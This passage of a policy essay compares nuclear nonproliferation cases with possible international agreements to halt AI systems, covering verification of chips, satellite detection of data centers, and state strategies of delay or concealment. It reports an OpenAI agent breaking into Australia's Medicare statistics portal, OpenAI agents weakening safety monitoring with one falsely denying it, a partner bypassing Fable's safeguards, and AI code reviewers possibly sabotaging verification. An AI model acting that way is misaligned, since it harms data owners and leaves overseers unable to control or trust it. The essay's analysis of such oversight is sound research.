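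### Leaving, or never joining

Article XV of the draft repeats the NPT's language about "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but adds conditions meant to stop states from using withdrawal as North Korea did. During the year's notice, a departing state would have to hand over its large groups of chips or destroy them under supervision. After the withdrawal, other states could still attack any project aimed at superintelligence.

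A state leaving to build such a system would hardly surrender its chips first, so the clause depends on the threat of force. MIRI acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea. It mentions stronger options that it left out of the text, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. These would help more than a longer notice period because they would work without the departing state's cooperation.

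Under MIRI's draft, a state could not protect its AI program by staying out, as Israel did with its nuclear program. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, and could use force against a project on its territory. They might not dare to use force against a country with nuclear weapons. MIRI hopes they would seldom face that choice, because a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country. It also admits that the political will for such a coalition does not exist.

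### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, relies on the threat of sabotage rather than a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project, because the rival might conquer it or lose control of its own system. The state would start by spying and covertly tampering with the training, then turn to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think states are already in it.

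The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about the project's progress. The United States badly misjudged Iraq's weapons programs in 2003. A government that lost a known data center to sabotage would also have good reason to hide the next one, as Iraq hid its enrichment work after Osirak.

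Still, the threat of sabotage could give a halt demand some force. Without it, or sanctions, a state could simply say no.

### What governments have kept out of the rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the most detailed AI laws, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defense entirely. It also lets governments leave out activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law.

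These exclusions are defensible, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the United States and Britain would probably not have signed a convention that covered their armed forces. But they go further than those in nuclear safeguards. A state that takes uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine must still tell the IAEA how much it has taken, whereas neither AI text requires a government to report that an excluded system exists. The AI exclusions resemble non-acknowledgement, except that states wrote them into the rules before anyone had asked about a particular system.

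The American government has been blunter about international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. This open refusal by a state doesn't quite fit any of the four responses. The nearest nuclear parallel is a government that openly declined to join the NPT.

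China's government sounds more accommodating. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But the 2023 document also stresses respect for national sovereignty, and neither proposal would let foreigners inspect or stop a Chinese system, so China can support such a body at little risk to its own projects. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement requires no inspection.

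### Grok and the American threat to Britain

In late 2025 people began using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asked X for an explanation, found it unsatisfactory, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that Ofcom could fine X or ask a court to block it.

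The American government stepped in before Ofcom had reached a decision. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, told a British broadcaster that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech", as quoted in Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation*. City AM's *Trump official warns UK on ‘Russia-style’ X ban after Grok row* reports that she compared the possible block of X to Russian censorship. The State Department was reportedly considering barring British officials from traveling to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*.

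The company X made a concession by restricting Grok's image tool, which resembles Iran's partial cooperation and may have weakened the case for a block. The US government used none of the four responses. It threatened the government making the demand, on behalf of a company that had not yet been punished. The closest precedent is its lobbying to protect Israel, an ally, at the IAEA's 2010 General Conference, though this time the government it threatened was also an ally.

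Ofcom did not withdraw. On 27 January it repeated that it could seek a court order, but spoke of a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*). British law makes a block a last resort, so Ofcom's caution may have had nothing to do with the threats. Rogers objected on free-speech grounds, and nobody claimed that Grok's image tool was a national-security asset. But if the United States would consider sanctioning British officials over such a tool, it would probably do more for a system its armed forces relied on.

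### The order of 12 June 2026

In the clearest case of a government stopping an advanced AI system, the United States acted against an American company. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

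The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license for a certain export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that nobody had applied export controls to the use of an AI model before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether they apply, because a user abroad only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

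The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It adds that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. War on the Rocks blames the dispute on the lack of any trusted procedure for testing such a claim. Two rival governments would find it much harder than an American company and its own government to agree on what a model had done.

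Once Anthropic had a legal order, it used none of the four responses. It objected publicly but complied the same evening. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had earlier turned down a request, which suggests that a company's cooperation depends on whether the state can compel it. No other government could have compelled Anthropic as quickly as the United States did.

The order was also much narrower than a halt demand. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop training, and it allowed the company's American staff to keep using both models. The government also did not have to prove to anyone else that the models were off. The order was meant to keep a powerful system out of foreign hands, so it is better evidence that Washington regards such models as national-security assets than that Washington would stop running one at another country's request.

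The order made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, writes that the shutdown angered Europeans, hurt people who used the models to defend computer networks, and helped Chinese competitors. Governments that depended on American models learned that Washington could turn them off without warning. Some will presumably want their own systems, and would then have more to lose if told to halt.

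### The secret testing framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and then to design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

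Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the text of the White House's AI pre-release review framework on 7 August and then sued for it. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

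A state made this decision, but it falls short of non-acknowledgement because the American government confirmed that the framework exists and listed its title and date. The request also came from Americans under American law. The effect on a foreign government is similar, though. If Washington answered a halt demand by saying it had already tested the system and found it safe, nobody outside could see what the test required.

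### The Medicare breach

Australia had to deal with an AI system run by a foreign company. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The company was using it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

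OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

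OpenAI's conduct resembles delay, though by a company rather than a state. It could have hidden the breach but did not, so "concealment" would be too harsh. The comparison with Iran is loose, because Iran delayed answering inspectors who already had questions, while Australia did not know there was anything to ask. Australia depended on OpenAI to report the breach, much as the IAEA depends on a state's first declaration, but Australia had neither a deadline for the report nor any right to check it.

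The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for developers, according to the law firm Dundas Lawyers. The plans predated the breach, which gave them more support. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) shows that the government already intended to bring AI standards to parliament in early 2027.

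None of this was a demand to halt an AI system. Albanese asked for faster warning, and the new law would set conditions for companies that do business in Australia. An Australian regulator could fine such a company, but it would have no right to enter a data center in the United States to confirm that an agent had stopped.

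## What could be hidden: AI systems compared with nuclear plants

An Australian inspector who got into an American data center would find much less to measure than an IAEA inspector finds at an enrichment plant. Uranium can be weighed, and it leaves particles that are very hard to clean up, as Iran learned at the Kalaye workshop. A data center has chips to count, uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but copying a model's weights changes nothing outside the computer.

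| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Weight and isotopes | Number, type and power use | Only the copies they are shown |
| What past use leaves behind | Particles, waste and altered isotope ratios | Logs, which the owner keeps | Nothing |
| What a theft or diversion does to the declared stock | Leaves it short | Leaves it short | Leaves it complete |
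| What satellites can see | Enrichment plants and reactors, unless they are buried or disguised | Cooling equipment and substations at large sites | Nothing |

### No isotope ratios

The main criticism of the nuclear comparison is that AI has no equivalent of an isotope ratio. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so in 1992 the IAEA could tell from a few samples, without relying on North Korea's declaration, that the country had separated plutonium in three different years. Chips used to train a banned model look the same afterwards as chips used to forecast the weather.

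*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the inspection rules of 33 arms control treaties with what an AI treaty would need. It finds that an AI inspector would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector looking for sarin only has to establish whether it is present, because it has no civilian use. AI inspectors would also be hard to hire, because the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

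A model's capabilities are hard to judge, even with access to it. In June 2026 the American government and Anthropic both had access to Fable but could not agree on how dangerous a flaw in it was. A treaty can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting a quantity instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of operations used in training. The number of chips multiplied by the time they have run gives a ceiling on the operations they can have performed, much as a reactor's running time limits the plutonium it can have made. Inspectors could apply such a limit without deciding what the model can do.

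States would still need to agree on a limit for AI training. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium was the same in 2022 as in 2001, but four published proposals for AI agreements set different limits. One would ban training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25, and two above 10^27, so the strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest.

### Three problems, and the one that fails first

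The usual reply to the critics is that advanced chips are scarce and traceable. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the memory these processors need, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Arms control offers a model for monitoring their factories. Under a 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left.

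Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, test how far this reply holds. They start from the principle that wherever enough chips exist to break an agreement, someone must be monitoring them. This gives inspectors three problems to solve:

- Stop the monitored chips from doing forbidden work.
- Make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- Find the chips that are already somewhere else.

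Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, which concentrate on monitored chips, and conclude that finding hidden chips is the task that would fail first. As training methods improve, smaller sites are enough to break the rules. This makes monitoring known chips more expensive but not impossible, since inspectors check them one by one and can cut the power to a whole site as a last resort. New chips still have to come from a handful of factories, but a small hidden site resembles ordinary buildings, and there are far more of those to search. Inspectors failed in the same way in Iraq, where they missed an enrichment program while counting fuel next door.

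If inspectors controlled all new chips, a state's hidden stock could not grow, so they would have to search for it only once, when the state joined. Much would then depend on the state's first declaration, as it did in North Korea in 1992, but inspectors could not use chemical analysis to check it.

### Where the chips are

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data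 centers.

The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which matches that total. The 660,000 are Epoch's estimate of what smugglers brought into China through 2025 despite American export controls, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on chips that had disappeared from legitimate sales and the other on what brokers in China were selling.

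The central estimate is that about a third of China's AI computing capacity arrived this way. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Diverted chips still have a recorded owner, so some of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch traced may not be at the locations listed in their owners' records.

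Trade records can expose some hidden hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is AI's closest equivalent to the IAEA's "material unaccounted for", but the scale is very different. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the missing $3.2 billion would pay for roughly 100,000 of them, enough to train a leading model by Barnett's estimate.

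Some forecasters are more optimistic. *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China audit each other's data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the forecasters think the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records. They calculate that a state training a military AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

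China has about 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's figures, so 1.5% would be 30,000. That is within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 for training a leading model. The 98.5% also looks too high for China, since smugglers make customer records misleading. Inspectors might still find many of the smuggled chips, because anyone training a large model has to bring the chips together or connect them.

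### What satellites can see

States can watch each other without consent, using methods called national technical means. The best known of these are satellites, which can photograph a state from orbit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that protect these methods from interference. All ten were in agreements between two parties, which suggests that an agreement between the United States and China could include one.

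Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The cloud company CoreWeave has a site in Chester, Virginia, with 82 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to about 88,000 H100 chips. In *CoreWeave Chester VA*, Epoch AI infers that one building there is in use from the fans on its cooling towers, which were moving when the satellite passed.

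These images show that machines are running, but not what they are computing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, whose machines were mining Bitcoin. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it.

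Satellites may also miss smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

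Four small sites are not much evidence for where the detection limit lies. The test shows that 10 MW sites are detectable, but intelligence agencies with better images and other sources may well find smaller ones. Still, cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect some limit near that size. A 10 MW data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor but has the cooling towers or large chillers of a much bigger building, so it looks odd from above. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel.

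Clymer's test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger sites in that range would be hard to hide.

Inspecting declared sites looks more feasible. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325. The IAEA already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so inspecting every large data center would be a task of similar scale. At 0.1 MW and above, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and many other buildings use as much power.

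### A month of training on one megawatt

Suppose that the draft agreement were in force, with its ban on training above 10^24 operations, and a state had failed to declare 1,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is an assumption, the time needed to reach the limit is:

- 1,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^17 operations a second
- 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

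The site would draw about 1 MW, a tenth of what satellites can reliably detect. The assumed chip speed is conservative. With less precise arithmetic, chips can reach 10^15 operations a second, and the run would then take under 12 days.

The result depends heavily on where the limit is. If the agreement banned training only above 10^27 operations, as two of the other proposals would, the same 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 79 years to reach it, and 10,000 would need eight. To finish quickly, a state would need something like 100,000, which would take about 290 days and draw 100 MW. A site of that size is hard to hide, so satellites could help a great deal in enforcing the higher limit, but not the lower one.

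The higher limit would not stay adequate for long. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites, an AI that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over six years. Astral Codex Ten similarly concludes that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university. Limits on uranium don't have this problem, because better engineering cannot reduce the amount needed for a bomb a thousandfold.

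### Research on eight chips

An agreement could slow that decline by restricting research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a rule, from search warrants to automated code reviews. Scher works at MIRI and helped write the draft, but does not claim that verification would be easy.

Much of this research would be hard to detect because it needs very little equipment. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, and the draft would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, and calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge.

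One of the 28 methods, reviewing the training code used in large data centers, addresses part of the problem. A secret laboratory could test ideas on a few chips, but would probably need a large data center to make full use of those ideas, and inspectors would be monitoring most of these centers. They could look in the code for techniques that no permitted research had produced. This would not help if the state also had a large secret data center.

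Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. The nuclear record supports this. American visitors to Dimona never found the underground separation plant, but a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, photographed it. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for leading AI research, so agencies would know roughly whom to watch. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research themselves before any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer people, leaving fewer who might reveal it.

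A right to inspect suspected sites might also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments hesitate to accuse a state that has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, which would help at sites where inspectors can already measure activity.

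### Six ways to watch a known data center

Inspectors would have more ways to check for violations at declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

Half of the scheme's verification methods are technical. Security features built into the chips could record their work, devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, and sensors could measure power use to estimate how many operations the chips had performed. The other half rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images are only a supplement because a determined state could get around them.

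The technical methods are not ready. A government would have to trust security features in chips that its rival may have designed or made. Cable devices and sensors partly avoid this problem because inspectors could add them to existing equipment, but inspectors might need millions of these devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, nevertheless judges that checking AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years with serious effort from governments. In one of its schemes, inspectors would install purpose-built monitoring hardware, and a data center that both sides had verified would analyze the results without revealing either side's secrets.

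Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A government would find it hard to keep that many people quiet about a forbidden project, though it might use a much smaller, more carefully chosen team.

All six methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Training on 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month falls below that scale, and so does running one copy of a finished model.

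### Proving that a system has stopped

A state told to halt a named system would have to prove that training had stopped, that the model was not running, and that no copy of it remained.

Stopping a large training run is the easiest step to prove. If inspectors know which data center is doing the training, they can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even where every other form of monitoring leaves doubts, though a government would much prefer sensors that let permitted work continue. A shutdown cannot prove that nobody has moved a half-trained model elsewhere. But if the run had been using 100,000 H100-equivalents and the new site had 1,000, the remaining work would take a hundred times as long, so even an imperfect halt would gain a good deal of time.

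Proving that a finished model is not running is much harder, since running it may take only a few chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a deployment this small could fall within the sensors' margin of error and involve too few people to make a whistleblower likely. The methods it finds most promising, chips with built-in security and devices on the cables, also need the most development. Scher adds that monitoring what models are doing would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant group of chips.

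Even if a state switched off all its declared data centers, which Barnett suggests as a last resort, this would show only that the model was not running in the declared ones.

Inspectors may therefore be able to prove that a state is not running a model on a large scale, but not that it isn't running it at all. Limiting the number of copies would help if the concern was thousands of agents working together, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but much less if one copy could do serious harm.

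A state might never be able to prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights, so the only remedy is to prevent copying from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them. In *Plan A*, data centers have connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage drives.

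Nuclear inspectors face a milder form of the copying problem. The IAEA could never rule out hidden copies of Iraq's weapon designs, and Iran kept its own archive until Israel stole part of it. Inspectors could tolerate this because a state with a design still needs uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. Someone with a copy of an AI system's weights needs only chips to run it, and chips exist in the millions and have many lawful uses. Inspectors who could not account for the copies would have to go back to watching the chips that might run them.

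### False assurances in good faith

A government can also give a false assurance in good faith. In Iraq, two scientists had kept enrichment documents or equipment, apparently without orders, so even an honest official could have been wrong about what remained. With AI, the system itself may cause the error. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so.

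A minister who told another government that an AI system was off would probably be relying on the company that ran it. The company would be relying on its logs and monitoring software, and perhaps on other AI systems that review them. OpenAI did not record the June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal until August, so the US government could not have given an accurate answer about it in July. Inspectors would face the same risk if they used AI to review code, as Scher proposes. Scher warns that users might trick the AI reviewers, or that the reviewers might sabotage the verification.

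A power meter that inspectors install and read themselves would avoid this risk because it does not depend on the AI system's reports. But it would cover only the data centers they already knew about.

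## Which response a state would probably choose

Inspectors can install a power meter in a data center only if the government lets them in. Three theories from the study of arms control and nuclear weapons help predict whether it would, and how it might resist. Applying them to AI is an argument by analogy.

### What inspection gives away

Arms races are so expensive that rivals could often both gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame the inspections an agreement would need. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack the country they are visiting. Sometimes any access that would let inspectors catch cheating would also be too dangerous for the inspected country to allow.

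In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The first state loses the benefits of the deal if its secret effort succeeds, because everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if the effort fails but the other side detects it. If we ignore discounting of the future, the state will comply as long as:

- (*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)) × value of the deal ≥ *s* × value of the weapon − cost of trying

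Here *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that inspectors detect it. Suppose the deal is worth 4, the weapon is worth 20, and an attempt takes resources worth 0.5. If *s* is 10%, *d* must be about 31% to deter the state. If *s* is 20%, *d* must be about 84%. These figures are invented, but they show why a technology that advances quickly needs much closer inspection.

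The model implies that if closer inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but could not agree on land and air forces, which needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown France how little Britain had in its stores. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided it could not accept them itself. The two superpowers agreed on a missile treaty in 1987, after the Americans devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

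Iraq after 1990 is their most debatable case. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared a coup, not because it had weapons to hide. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which guarded Saddam and also concealed weapons programs. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. Fear of a coup explains the disputes over the palaces well, but it does not explain why Iraq drove its separation equipment from one army camp to another in 1991 to keep inspectors from seeing it.

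A data center could pose the same problem, since a state may use the same chips for intelligence work and for the disputed system. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be milder in a country with a free press and privately owned sites. That would make inspection easier for the United States to accept than for China, at least until the US military moves into the same buildings.

### Technologies with many uses

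How much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check depends on the technology. If its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. If a state uses it for many purposes, a close look reveals a great deal about the state's other forces and industries.

Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that makes reactor fuel looks much like one that makes bomb material, but it is separate from the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, while governments were negotiating the NPT, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they did not mention a risk to anything else.

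Space weapons have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. Talks failed then and twice more in the 1980s. Bad relations alone do not explain this, because the two countries signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the talks on space weapons were stalled.

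Cyber weapons and drones also have both problems, and no arms control treaty limits either. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. AI probably belongs in this group. The group is small and some of its members are new, so this record is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, governments may find it easier to agree on what AI systems must not do than on which systems may exist, though they could then act only after a system had done harm.

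### Hiding, sheltering, hedging and sprinting

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studies how states go about getting nuclear weapons. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes four strategies:

- *Hedging* is developing the means to build a bomb without deciding to build one.
- *Sprinting* is building one openly, as fast as possible.
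- *Sheltered pursuit* is building one while a major power tolerates and protects the effort.
- *Hiding* is building one in secret.

Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, predicts which strategy a state will choose from a short series of questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in order in a review, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, if a great power has formally promised to defend it, or if its politicians do not agree on wanting a bomb. If none of these applies, the state sprints when it is too strong for others to stop. A weaker state relies on a protector if it has one, and hides if it does not.

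The 2017 article draws on a classification of every state that pursued nuclear weapons and a detailed study of India. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, the book's model gets more than 85% of historical cases right. That is a good score, but it somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because Narang already knew the history when he devised the categories.

In this scheme, Israel and North Korea were sheltered by a protector, Iraq hid, and Iran hedged. The United States and China would be sprinters in AI. NDU Press (2024) calls sprinters "untouchable" because threats from other countries do not hold them back. A smaller country would need a protector or a good place to hide its program.

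Narang's strategies describe how states build weapons, not how they respond to a demand to stop. Israel and North Korea both built theirs under a major power's protection, but Israel said nothing about its bombs while North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

### Five conditions compared

The table compares the four nuclear cases on five conditions that seem to have shaped how each state responded. It also includes two imagined AI states. The leading state resembles the United States or China. The smaller state has its own AI program but imports its chips and has no veto in the Security Council.

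| State | Treaty membership | Visible footprint | Protector or veto | Value of time | Cost of admission | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1960s | None | Reactor in view, separation plant underground | United States | High until it had a device in 1967 | High: Arab states might have sought a bomb | Concealment, then non-acknowledgement |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | NPT | Large plants, mostly unnoticed before 1991 | None | Low: sanctions continued | High: each admission made the end of sanctions less likely | Concealment |
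| North Korea, 1992–2006 | NPT, until a disputed exit in 2003 | One well-known site | China | High: it needed time to make a bomb | High before its first test, low afterwards | Withdrawal |
| Iran, 2002–2026 | NPT | Large plants, known since 2002 | Russia and China, in part | High: it gained uranium and skill | High: referral, and later the risk of attack | Delay |
| Leading AI state | None | Large data centers in view, weights invisible | Its own veto | Possibly very high | Low for having the system, high if it is out of control | Probably delay or open refusal |
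| Smaller AI state | None | Fewer chips, which suppliers can count | Only if a major power shelters it | High, but it depends on imports | The same, plus the risk of losing its chip supply | Probably delay |

Four cases cannot show which of five conditions mattered most, but treaty membership clearly affected how states resisted. Israel could decline to comment because it had no obligation to declare its nuclear material. The other three had promised to declare theirs, so inspectors could catch them in a false statement. Having a protector had more to do with whether resistance worked. Israel and North Korea had protectors and got their weapons. Iraq had none when the United States invaded, and Iran's friends voted against its critics but did not stop the bombing.

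A leading AI state would be free from treaty obligations, as Israel is, and would not need a protector. It could also admit to having a powerful AI system with little harm to itself, since companies advertise theirs. But it would not want to admit that it had lost control of one, because that would give rivals a reason to sabotage the system and its own citizens a reason to demand an explanation.

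The smaller state would be much easier to pressure. Its suppliers know roughly how many chips they have sold it and can stop selling it more. If it relies on foreign models, it could lose access to them as quickly as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

### When another month of delay pays

A government that receives a halt demand does not have to choose at once between complying and refusing for good. It can wait a month and then decide again. Waiting pays as long as:

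- gain from the month > chance of enforcement that month × cost of enforcement

Suppose another month of using the system would benefit the state by 1 unit, and enforcement, such as sanctions or an attack, would harm it by 20. The state then gains on average by waiting if the chance of enforcement that month is below 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

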